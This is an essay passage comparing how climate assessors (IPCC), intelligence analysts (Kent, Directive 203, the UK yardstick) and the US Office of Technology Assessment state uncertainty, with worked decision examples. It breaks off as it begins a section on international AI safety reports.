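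They may have been reading the two scales as a single measure of how far to trust a claim. "Very likely" and "very high confidence" would then mean nearly the same thing, and authors would choose between them according to whether they had numbers. Most of the authors Janzwood interviewed kept the scales separate. For them, likelihood is the result of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence is a judgement about how good that analysis is. The guidance does not make clear which reading is right, and the difference matters when a sentence uses both scales.

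The fifth assessment's statements on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, show the difficulty. In 2013 the IPCC said that sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with high confidence, and very unlikely to be above 6°C, with medium confidence. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, so the chance of a value above 6°C can be at most 34%. Because this limit follows from the first statement by arithmetic, it should also have high confidence. The IPCC seems to have had both high and medium confidence about the same outcome.

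In 2018, Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed resolving the contradiction by attaching confidence to the probability range instead of the outcome. The same evidence can then support a narrow range with less confidence and a wide range with more. For example, the IPCC had medium confidence that the chance of more than 6°C of warming was 0–10%, and high confidence that it was no more than about a third.

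In a simplified version, suppose scientists have three estimates of the chance of exceeding 6°C. Two methods that most scientists trust give 4% and 8%. A third, which fewer trust but nobody has refuted, gives 25%. A range of 0–10% fits only the first two, so the scientists state it with medium confidence. A range of 0–33% fits all three, so they can state it with high confidence.

The range an official uses can change a decision. Suppose a protective measure costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if climate sensitivity turned out to be above 6°C. On average, the measure pays for itself if the chance of that is more than 20%. An official who considers only the 0–10% range will reject it. One who considers the 0–33% range will see that it might be worthwhile. The official has good reason to use the wider range if a mistake would be hard to undo.

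The proposal makes the statements logically consistent, but it requires more of authors who already struggle with the existing scales. It may also go against habit. In the survey by Kause and colleagues, experts gave slightly wider ranges for a term when it was labelled medium confidence than when it was labelled high confidence, whereas Helgeson and colleagues pair wider ranges with more confidence. The survey kept the term fixed and changed the label, while the proposal keeps the evidence fixed and changes the range, so the two are compatible. An author or reader could still easily confuse them.

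As a simpler remedy, Mach and colleagues suggested abolishing the confidence scale, replacing the grades for evidence and agreement with five levels of "scientific understanding", and preferring likelihood alone wherever authors can give one. That would make sentences easier to read, but it would also hide some progress. The IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 1990 and in 2013, although the research behind it had grown enormously. A likelihood alone would not have shown that growth.

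### The seventh assessment

In August 2025, the IPCC appointed 664 authors for its seventh assessment, according to the draft report of its October 2025 session (IPCC, 2026). Outside experts could review the first draft on physical science from 10 August to 2 October 2026, as the IPCC (2026) announced in July.

The authors appear to be using the 2010 guidance, which the IPCC also kept for the sixth assessment. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two workshops in Reading that February, cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. The IPCC has not formally endorsed the briefing, but its slides for the same workshops (IPCC, 2026) also list confidence language among the requirements of an assessment. A July 2023 workshop at the University of East Anglia had called for new uncertainty rules that would work across disciplines.

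The IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025) included a workshop on methods, partly to see whether systematic reviews could improve the grading of uncertainty. In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on a question, select them by stated rules and assess their quality. The IPCC planned the workshop for October 2025, before the authors first met, because it had learned from experience that new rules are hard to apply once work has begun. The workshop took place in February 2026, after the assessment had started.

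The problem is more urgent because the climate literature doubles every five to six years. The Reading briefing says AI can help find and sort papers but cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings. It cites research in which general-purpose language models were overconfident and specialised ones could not reproduce the reasoning behind the IPCC's levels. Those results are about particular models and do not establish the briefing's broader claim that the limits are inherent in how such systems work.

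The most concrete attempt to improve the grading concerns climate policies that governments have already tried. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch and colleagues (2026) argue that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that others could not replicate. They propose basing these statements on systematic reviews of studies that measured a policy's effects, with intermediate steps for subjects that have no such review.

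Medical researchers already do something similar with a system called GRADE. They check whether the studies are biased, whether the results conflict, whether the studies address the question directly, how precise the results are, and whether researchers have left disappointing results unpublished. A well-designed study of a carbon tax in Sweden, for example, might still be only indirect evidence about one in India. Two teams that answered these questions separately could compare their answers and find out why their confidence differed, which is difficult when each has only chosen "medium".

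Systematic reviews involve judgement in choosing the question, the search terms and the studies, and some IPCC author teams have declined to use them for that reason. But a review at least lets other people see and criticise those choices. The method's dependence on past experience is a bigger limitation. Miersch and colleagues can grade a claim about what carbon taxes have done because governments have imposed them and researchers have measured the results. There are no such results to review for a policy that no government has tried or a technology that nobody has used.

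## The case for stating odds: intelligence estimates

Climate authors can leave out a claim they cannot support, but intelligence analysts often have to answer anyway, because an official has asked them a question and will act within days or weeks whatever they reply. For this reason, people who want odds in official estimates think that whoever knows most about a question should answer it, even on thin evidence, and tell the reader how probable the outcome is.

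Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, written in 1964 for the CIA's internal journal, describes a briefing officer with photographs of a foreign airfield. The officer reports that the longest runway is 10,000 feet long, that the field is almost certainly military, and that the country will probably extend its runways sooner or later. The photographs show the runway's length. The evidence that the field is military is strong but circumstantial, and Kent put the odds at about 90%. The prediction of an extension has almost no evidence behind it, and the country's leaders may not have decided yet. It would count as speculation in a climate chapter. But Kent thought that judgements make up most of the important passages in intelligence, because governments guard most closely the plans that others most want to know.

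Analysts who said a question was impossible to answer were asked "what are you paid for, anyway?" or threatened with the prospect of people who knew far less being consulted. That threat is the best argument for answering, because a weak estimate from the best-informed people is better than a weaker one from somebody else, provided that readers know it is weak. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on what experts owe to officials, adds that expert knowledge can do harm if it makes officials too confident, or if experts hedge so much that somebody else's overstated claim replaces it.

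Kent accepted that some questions have no answer. Officials once demanded tables showing how a foreign country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts supplied the tables as planning assumptions, not estimates, and printed a red warning over them in case somebody separated them from the text.

### "A serious possibility"

On 20 March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow. *Yugoslavia*, a CIA briefing paper from that spring, reproduces the conclusion. The agencies could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. Soviet leaders might expect an invasion to succeed without Western intervention, fear that it would start a general war, or be ready for one. But the agencies called an attack that year "a serious possibility"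 because of military and propaganda preparations in neighbouring countries.

A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20%, another about 80%, and the rest something in between. When the agencies updated the estimate on 4 May, they used the same phrase.

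Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, then drew up a table of words and odds. They began with eleven phrases, each with a number, but decided that the evidence could never justify such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five steps: "almost certain" (93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). Each had a margin of 5 to 12 points on either side.

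Kent also wanted analysts to stop putting adjectives in front of "possible". The word alone would mean that something important might happen but nobody could estimate the odds, and readers could then plan for it. This gives an author an alternative to inventing a number or saying nothing. It works only if the author uses the word rarely, since readers who see "possible" on every page will stop noticing it.

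The table also had problems. A 30% chance of something terrible matters a great deal, but "probably not" makes it sound negligible. And if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, multiplying them makes "we believe it is likely" mean 56%, which no author intends.

The table's opponents, whom Kent called "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision. They also said that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the analyst chose the word. Kent admitted that this was true and deplored it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey in the same issue of the journal, found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, and much disagreement about other terms. Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and took to nagging colleagues instead.

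### Percentages at the Pentagon

Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could give percentages, so could intelligence analysts. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the experiment that followed. Much of the pressure came from Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who kept complaining about phrases such as "it is believed".

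In January 1976 the DIA began to print a percentage beside some judgements, along with a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the source material. It then surveyed 750 readers. Of the 128 who replied, most liked the percentages but few liked the letters. From July the agency gave percentages for every major judgement in one of its bulletins and dropped the letters. IPCC summaries, by contrast, have moved towards confidence levels.

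A reply rate of 17% is weak evidence of demand, because enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. A CIA research centre interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence for a 1977 study and found that the numerical scales had made little impression. The DIA kept using percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years.

Marchio found no document that explains the end of the experiment, but several causes seem likely. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Some analysts had too little training, and the agency did not consistently check whether its judgements came true, so nobody could tell whether events given a 70% chance happened 70% of the time. A CIA employee who took a course on statistics for analysts found that their office had no interest in using it. Congressional investigations, budget cuts and crises abroad also distracted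 the agencies. Of these causes, only the lack of checking suggests a fault in the numbers themselves, and the DIA could have corrected it.

Percentages did not disappear entirely. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space programme rated the likelihood of future developments on a five-step scale, from less than 10% to more than 90%. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, urged intelligence agencies to attach numerical probabilities whenever possible. It argued that without numbers, analysts cannot find out how accurate they are.

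### Directive 203

The current American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2007 and replaced in 2015. Congress had demanded better statements of uncertainty after the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

Under the directive, analysts writing about a foreign battery company might say, "The company will probably begin mass production by 2031. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it depends on one source." "Probably" means a 55–80% chance. The confidence level is in a separate sentence because the directive forbids analysts to combine it with a likelihood in one sentence.

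Analysts have to separate evidence from assumptions, state any assumption the judgement depends on, such as continued state subsidies, and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change their view. For example, an order for more factory equipment might raise the odds, and a cancelled lithium contract might lower them. For a technology that changes quickly, these signs may be the most useful part of the text, because readers can keep checking them after the estimate is out of date.

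The rules on confidence have worked badly. The National Intelligence University's paper on likelihood and confidence, which ODNI released in 2024 with information up to April 2019, traces the problem to the 2007 directive, which required confidence levels without defining them. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the chance of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most products, which tells readers very little.

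The 2015 version put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, but the confusion continued. It lists factors that may affect confidence, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, but does not define the difference between high and moderate confidence. The university's researchers set out four options: clarify the guidance, rebuild the concept of confidence, replace it, or change nothing. They asked readers for opinions and did not choose one.

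The confusion had already affected a published estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 places in the key judgements of the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme where "confidence" indicated how probable a statement was. The front of the document carefully explained the difference between confidence and probability, but no key judgement gave both.

### The British yardstick

British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (March 2025) sets out the scale's seven ranges.

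| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
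| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The British ranges have gaps between them, and there is no term for exactly 50%. "Realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase Kent wanted to abolish, although the British scale at least gives it a number. Neither country's "likely" matches the IPCC's, which starts at 66%, so an outcome with a 60% chance would be "likely" in an intelligence estimate but not in an IPCC report.

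The UK rules on confidence are more specific than the American ones. Analysts use a standard evaluation tool to judge the information they have, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is, and then rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. They also explain in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Analysts who disagree can see which of the three criteria they disagree about. Complexity and change will probably lower confidence in most judgements about a new technology, however good the sources are.

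Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, a paper from the methodology lab of Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposes a different use for confidence. The analyst starts with the base rate, the frequency of such events in a reference class, and adjusts it toward their own view, moving further when they are more confident. In a simple version, if the base rate is 10% and the analyst's own view is 50%, the estimate might move a quarter of the way, to 20%, with low confidence and three quarters of the way, to 40%, with high confidence. The reader gets one number. Without an agreed reference class, though, people would only end up arguing about the base rate instead.

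### When the best guess misleads

Friedman and Zeckhauser think most analysts look for the one correct answer when they should describe the range of possible outcomes and the probability of each.

In an invented case, analysts give a foreign government a 60% chance of surviving the year, a 30% chance of handing over power peacefully and a 10% chance of collapsing into civil war. An ambassador who reads only their best guess, that the government will survive, will keep the embassy open. Evacuating the staff now would cost $5 million, while rescuing them during a war would cost $200 million. Staying therefore costs an average of 0.10 × $200 million, or $20 million, which is four times the cost of leaving. The ambassador makes the wrong decision even though the analysts correctly identified the most likely outcome.

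Words alone would not solve the problem. The ambassador should leave if the chance of war is above 2.5%, because 2.5% of $200 million is $5 million. Directive 203 uses "almost no chance" for both 1% and 4%, although the ambassador should stay at 1% and leave at 4%. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest rounding most probabilities to the nearest five percentage points but giving small ones more exactly.

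Analysts also have a reason to hide their doubts if their superiors judge them by how often they are right. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine an analyst in 2012 who thinks that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, has a 60% chance of lasting the year. If she simply predicts that he will stay and gets one point for being right, she can expect 0.6 points. If she gives both probabilities and her score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A better rule would penalise her by the square of her error. Her expected penalty would then be 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for giving both probabilities and 0.4 for the flat prediction.

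Friedman and Zeckhauser examined 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994. They found that 53% described a single possibility without explaining any alternative, and only 4% used any numbers to express probability. One estimate, on the crisis in the Soviet Union in 1990, gave numerical odds for more than two outcomes. It presented four scenarios in a single figure, each with a rough probability and two or three bullet points.

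A longer list may also reduce arguments among the writers. Agencies that favor different answers often settle on vague wording, but they can list all the answers and argue only about the odds. However, somebody still has to think of each possibility. Few people in the summer of 2010 would have listed uprisings across the Middle East, and a technology forecaster may leave out an invention nobody has imagined.

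### False precision and blame

Many analysts dislike percentages because readers may mistake a hunch for a measurement. The UK government uses words for this reason, since most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data. But an analyst who chooses between "likely" and "very likely" under Directive 203 has already decided whether the chance is above 80%. Printing only the word hides that decision but does not make it less precise. *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, a book chapter about such estimates, argues more broadly that anyone who thinks a subjective judgement contains some insight can express that insight as a percentage.

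That seems right for an analyst who has a view, but it is less convincing for the questions Kent marked "possible", where an analyst may be unable to choose between 5% and 60%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would print a number and state that confidence in it is low. A decision maker can use that, but only by paying attention to the confidence statement, and the Pentagon's readers in 1976 had little interest in such statements.

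In 2011, analysts advising Barack Obama disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that the estimates ran from 30 or 40% to 95%. Obama found the discussion confusing and called it a coin flip. In an interview carried by the Florida radio station WUSF (2014), Friedman said that this gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible figures. He thought the clearest report would have been one weighted average and a separate statement of confidence.

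Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range can always be condensed into one number. In the embassy example, if half the analysts say 2%, half say 18%, and the ambassador trusts both groups equally, the average cost of staying is still $20 million, the same as if everyone had said 10%. The disagreement does matter for deciding whether to wait for more information. Their argument conflicts with a proposal by Helgeson, Bradley and Hill for climate assessments, which lets an official who fears an irreversible mistake act on the upper end of a range. The single number is enough for someone willing to go by average costs, but someone who doubts the averages has a reason to ask for the range.

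*The Point Of Probabilities* disputes this account of what Obama meant. Obama later said that his advisers had offered "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of more useful information. On this reading, he was saying that nobody knew, rather than estimating the odds at 50%, and he had to decide anyway.

Experiments have tested part of the objection about false precision. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals assessments with and without numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information, the opposite of what critics feared. But participants who estimated probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially the weaker forecasters. Precise numbers may therefore mislead the people who write estimates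 more than those who read them. Training might help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that two minutes of it improved officials' judgements.

Some analysts find even the existing scale too fine. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst's opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, reports that few of the thousands of assessments its author wrote or edited used the directive's framework, and proposes four ranges instead of seven. Analysts might use a shorter scale more often, but it would be least useful for unlikely disasters, where a few percentage points can change the decision.

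The other objection is that stating odds exposes analysts to blame. An analyst who gives an event a 10% chance will look foolish if it happens, although such events should happen one time in ten. Calling it "a serious possibility" would have protected her either way. A long record is a better defence, because she can show that about ten of the hundred events she gave a 10% chance happened, but she can build that record only by using numbers.

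An analyst's record also helps only if her superiors look at it. Directive 203, which forbids her to avoid a hard judgement, at least provides an ombuds for complaints about political pressure. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances is teaching American analysts that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. Analysts who believe this have little reason to state odds.

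## The case for scenarios and options without odds: technology assessment offices

Analysts cannot give odds on some questions, even when they are willing to. In 1979 nobody could calculate the chance that industrial society would collapse after a nuclear war, because no such war had ever happened and much depended on how frightened people would behave. The staff who advised the US Congress on technology thought they could still write a useful report by describing what might follow, admitting which parts nobody could estimate, and setting out what legislators could do.

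The law required the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give Congress early warning about the effects of technology. As the Congressional Research Service explains, members wanted this information when they voted on bills, especially where the federal government might pay for, manage or regulate a technology. A legislator casting such a vote needs to know what each option would lead to, and authors can say a good deal about that without predicting which future will arrive.

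### Review and options

Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how OTA worked. A congressional committee, OTA's director or its board of legislators could request an assessment. Once the board approved the project, a small team ran it with an advisory panel of 12 to 20 scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labor and consumers, which usually met three times. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might then criticise the draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, but had to send the director and the board a memo listing the major ones and its replies. An assessment took one to two years and cost about $500,000.

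This process was better at catching bias than bad forecasts. A union representative on a panel could point out that a report had left out workers, but nobody on the panel could check a statement about what those workers would be doing in 20 years.

An assessment by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) normally explained the problem and then listed options for Congress. Many staff believed that the law forbade them to recommend one. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review of 18 reports by five staff members, found no such ban in the Act and no written policy against recommendations. Seven of the reports contained what the reviewers considered explicit or implicit recommendations, and the reviewers thought the evidence was strong enough to support them in three. Most of the congressional staff they interviewed thought OTA was "treading on thin ice" when it recommended anything,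 though many accepted that the evidence would occasionally favor one option overwhelmingly.

The reviewers were more worried about the options. About eight of the reports had little or no analysis of the options' costs, effectiveness or side effects, or of how they compared with each other. Teams had studied the problem through workshops, published research and case studies, but to come up with options, about half had relied on brainstorming and about half on what the reviewers recorded as the project director "sitting and thinking". Managers had chosen the 18 reports, so the office's typical work may have been weaker. Current and former congressional staff disagreed about whether they wanted options, but almost all said that any options in a report needed analysis.

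Even without a recommendation, a list of options can also be slanted. Only a few of the 18 reports included an option to reduce the federal government's role, and one outside expert saw ideological bias in OTA's habit of proposing more federal action. The reviewers thought the habit might be reasonable for an office that advised Congress, but warned that leaving out the alternatives would look partisan.

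Thirteen of the reports started from an existing problem, and five from a technology whose effects had to be worked out. The reviewers rated the policy analysis lower in those five, on both context and options. They drew no firm conclusion from so few reports, but suggested that existing problems may be easier to analyse than future ones.

### The town that was not bombed

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to explain in plain terms what a nuclear war would do to civilians in the United States and the Soviet Union. OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) works through four attacks of increasing size.

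| Attack | Immediate deaths | Described without a number |
|---|---|---|
| One city (Detroit or Leningrad) | 220,000 to 2.5 million | How far fires would spread |
| Oil refineries, with ten missiles | 1 to 5 million | How people would cope without fuel |
| Missile silos, and in some versions bomber and submarine bases | 1 to 20 million | Lasting psychological harm |
| Military and economic targets, with much of the arsenal | 20 to 160 million | Whether the economy would recover |

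The death tolls are projections, and the ranges come mostly from changing the assumptions. The attack on refineries would kill about 5 million Americans if the bombs exploded in the air, but a third fewer if they exploded on the ground and everyone used the best fallout shelter within two miles of home. The report did not estimate how likely any attack was. It also assumed that neither country would evacuate its cities first, so it did not have to predict the crisis that would lead to war.

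They did not print everything they considered. They tried to describe a small bomb that a terrorist group might set off in a city, but gave up because they could not work out its effects from research on military weapons.

The first finding of *The Effects of Nuclear War* is that the effects that cannot be calculated are at least as important as those that can. This is a strong argument for describing effects that nobody can measure, because leaving them out amounts to estimating them at zero. Military planners counted deaths from blast but left out deaths from the fires that the blast would start, because fires depend on weather and on how people have built their houses. That was sensible for officers who wanted to be certain of destroying a target. But a senator who used the same figures to imagine a war would underestimate it, because fires would certainly kill people.

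They also separated harms that were certain to occur, such as a shortage of doctors, from those whose likelihood was "as incalculable as their magnitude". The second group included a long economic decline, the break-up of the country, major epidemics and irreversible ecological damage. A reader could not work out odds from this list, but would know that the death tolls in the table did not cover all the harm.

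OTA worried that a list of possibilities would not convey what survivors would go through, so it commissioned a short story and printed it as an appendix. Nan Randall, a freelance journalist, set it in Charlottesville, Virginia, a university city that the bombs miss. Fallout arrives two and a half hours after the sirens. Within a week, refugees raise the population of the city and surrounding county from under 90,000 to 150,000, with only enough food for about three weeks. The hospitals fill up and lock their doors. The city manager takes almost unlimited powers, and when the government issues identity cards for food rations, a printer starts forging them within two days.

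OTA clearly labelled the story "informed speculation" in the main text, and explained in a note above it that the story was one of many possibilities and left out martial law and anarchy. Randall also kept it consistent with the calculations. Close to 100 million Americans die in the story, which is within the range for the largest attack.

The appendix reached far more people than the rest of the report. Webb (2019), in *The Day After*, explains how. The physicist Michael Riordan, who ran a small publishing house, rearranged the report into a book in 1982 and put Randall's story first. It also caught the attention of the director and the writer of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched the film on 20 November 1983, more than had watched any earlier television film, according to Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only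 a Movie!*. Webb adds that it moved President Reagan, who told its director by telegram in 1987 that it had played a part in that year's arms treaty with the Soviet Union.

Riordan told Webb that he would like to believe the story led to the treaty through a chain of causes, but could not prove it. The rest of the report also had some influence. Warner, who was no admirer of OTA, wrote that it supplied much of the technical information in *Freeze!*, a 1982 book by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield that argued for halting the arms race. Congress did not ignore the study, but the part that reached the public had the weakest evidence, and the film that carried it left out the ranges and assumptions.

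### The shield in space

In March 1983 Reagan called for research into a defence that could stop Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. Critics called the idea "Star Wars" because many of the proposed weapons were lasers and particle beams in space. OTA expected questions from Congress and hired Ashton Carter, a former employee then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study the subject. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) called the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect shield "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it.

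None of the weapons existed in the form the plan required, even in a laboratory. Carter wrote that nobody knew whether or when engineers could build them, and he offered no forecast. His argument rested on features of the contest that better lasers would not change.

Cost was one of them. Suppose ten Soviet warheads are heading for ten American missile silos, one for each, and interceptors never miss. If the United States wants to save just one silo, it can choose any of them and needs one interceptor. If it wants to save all of ten cities, it needs 100, because all ten warheads might be heading for the same city and short-range interceptors at one city cannot protect another. If the Soviet Union doubles its warheads, the United States has to buy one more interceptor to save a silo and 100 more to save the cities.

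Carter also pointed out that experts had already devised a countermeasure to every proposed defence. Most of these countermeasures, unlike the defences, needed only existing technology. The Soviet Union could aim more of its missiles at cities, or deliver bombs by aircraft, cruise missile or ship, which a missile shield would not stop.

A weaker shield raised questions of value as well as fact, and Carter took the usual OTA approach to them. The paper lists six purposes it might serve, such as protecting American missiles from a surprise attack, and eight side effects, such as a matching Soviet shield and the end of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. It leaves the choice to Congress.

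In June 1984 the deputy secretary of defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. According to Warner, the Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions", and critics also accused Carter of revealing secrets. OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside experts, who advised against withdrawing it. Warner dismisses all three as unsympathetic to missile defence, but gives evidence for only one, the physicist Charles Townes. The other two were a retired Air Force general and a former undersecretary of defense, whose backgrounds don't suggest hostility to the Pentagon.

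Warner's complaint about the paper's status is more convincing. Carter wrote a background paper, a type of document that OTA could publish without its board's approval. The paper cost $29,700, just below the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking. But a senator, the astronomer Carl Sagan and a former congressman writing in the New York Times all cited it as if it were OTA's conclusion, and Gibbons read long passages of it to a Senate committee. Few readers knew the difference between a background paper and an assessment, and OTA did little to explain it.

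The board had already ordered a full assessment, which the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published in 1985. Carter sat on its advisory panel, so it was not an independent check. OTA went into more technical detail in *SDI* (1988), named after the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's research programme. After almost two years of work, OTA concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported. One reason was that programmers probably could not write the necessary software in the foreseeable future. OTA was willing to use words such as "remote" and "likely" when it had an argument for them, but it did not tie them to numbers as intelligence analysts now do.

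Other expert bodies have also assessed a single bold claim about a technology. In its 2004 report on nanotechnology, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, considered the self-replicating machines behind the "grey goo" fear. In 2006, the US National Research Council considered molecular manufacturing, the idea of building products molecule by molecule. Experts can test such claims against physics and chemistry, but they have much less evidence for judging claims about how people will use a machine once it exists.

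### Closure and successors

In March 1984, before the argument over Carter's paper, Senator Ted Stevens, who sat on OTA's board, warned that taking on such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office. Congress stopped funding it eleven years later, but the link to missile defence is weak. According to the Congressional Research Service, OTA's opponents mainly argued that it duplicated the work of other bodies, at a time when Congress wanted to shrink the government. They also complained that its reports were slow, expensive and sometimes biased.

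The complaint about speed was fair, since the 1993 reviewers found that a report took 24 months on average, too long for some bills. But a slow report could still be useful, and the reviewers knew of several laws that drew on OTA reports about five years old. Nearly everyone they interviewed thought OTA was the best, or almost the best, source of policy advice on technology, but Congress later closed it anyway.

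The claim of duplication is harder to accept. In *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) said that the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), mostly evaluated existing programmes, while the Congressional Research Service gave quick answers on pending bills. Neither specialised in long technical studies of what might come next. This was OTA's view of itself, but Congress later acted as if something was missing when, from 2002, it directed GAO to carry out technology assessments.

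GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, about as many reports as OTA had finished in a single year in the early 1980s. In 2019, again at the direction of Congress, GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics office and planned to expand the staff from 49 analysts to 140. OTA had about 130 in 1992. GAO also has a design handbook for its assessments. A similar handbook would have helped OTA, whose new project directors told the 1993 reviewers that they felt adrift. Some members of Congress still wanted OTA back. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out.

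The idea spread abroad, and several European parliaments have technology assessment offices. Germany's office applied the scenario method to a long power cut. Like the Charlottesville story, its scenario assumes that the disaster has happened and follows the effects on hospitals, water and food. A power cut is an easier subject, because shorter ones happen often and engineers know how long a hospital's generator runs on a tank of fuel, so the office could check many of the steps. Randall had no similar experience to draw on for a country that had lost 100 million people.

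### Odds that readers supply

The obvious objection to this method is that readers will assign odds even if the report doesn't. A legislator who reads about a ruined city has to decide how much to spend on shelters, and any sum implies a view of how likely the war is. If the report gives no odds, the legislator will base them on the newspapers or on how vivid the story is.

Vividness is a poor guide to how likely a scenario is, because each detail makes the story easier to believe but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step plausible may well find the whole story plausible too. Authors can reduce the problem by writing several scenarios that end differently. OTA analysed four attacks but told the story of only one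 town, and it had too little information to write a matching story about a Soviet city.

Any choice of scenarios also conveys odds. OTA made a modest judgement about likelihood when it described its four attacks as possible and close to what the existing forces would do if ordered.

Reports that give no odds still imply something about them, but that is no reason for authors to make up a number. Careful analysis of the options can often make the exact odds matter less. Suppose a government expects cheap batteries to replace its old gas plants by 2031. Keeping the plants on standby would cost $30 million. Closing them would cost nothing if the batteries arrive on time, but shortages would cost $200 million if they do not. Standby is cheaper on average if the chance that the batteries fail to arrive is above 15%, since 15% of $200 million is $30 million. Authors can print that threshold without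 claiming to know the chance, and a legislator then only has to judge whether the chance is above or below it.

A third option may help even more. Suppose the government can pay $5 million for the right to reopen the plants quickly, which would cut the cost of shortages from $200 million to $40 million. On average, this is cheaper than closing the plants outright if the chance of failure is above about 3%, and cheaper than standby if it is below 62.5%. Experts who put the chance anywhere from 5% to 60% can therefore recommend the same policy. Analysts may come up with such an option just by thinking, but they need its costs and effects to show that it is a good one, and many of OTA's reports did not provide them.

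The method fails when the threshold falls inside the range experts consider plausible and nobody can find a better option. If the experts' estimates ran from 1% to 5%, the choice between closing the plants and paying for the right to reopen them would depend on the odds. Legislators would then have to guess the odds, which the authors were better placed to estimate.

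## How recent official reports on AI combine these approaches

International reports on AI draw on all of these methods. A single section may contain a projection with its condition stated, a forecaster's odds, and four scenarios without odds. The reports mostly lack the fixed vocabulary that climate assessors and intelligence analysts use.

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared assessment of the science on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired the work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) was an interim version, and the full report followed in January 2025. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), draws on research published before December 2025. Over 30 countries and international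 organisations nominated advisers, but the writers controlled the text and recommended no policies.

The UN General Assembly set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. The panel (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026 and its first short brief on a single topic that September.

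### Doubt under its own heading

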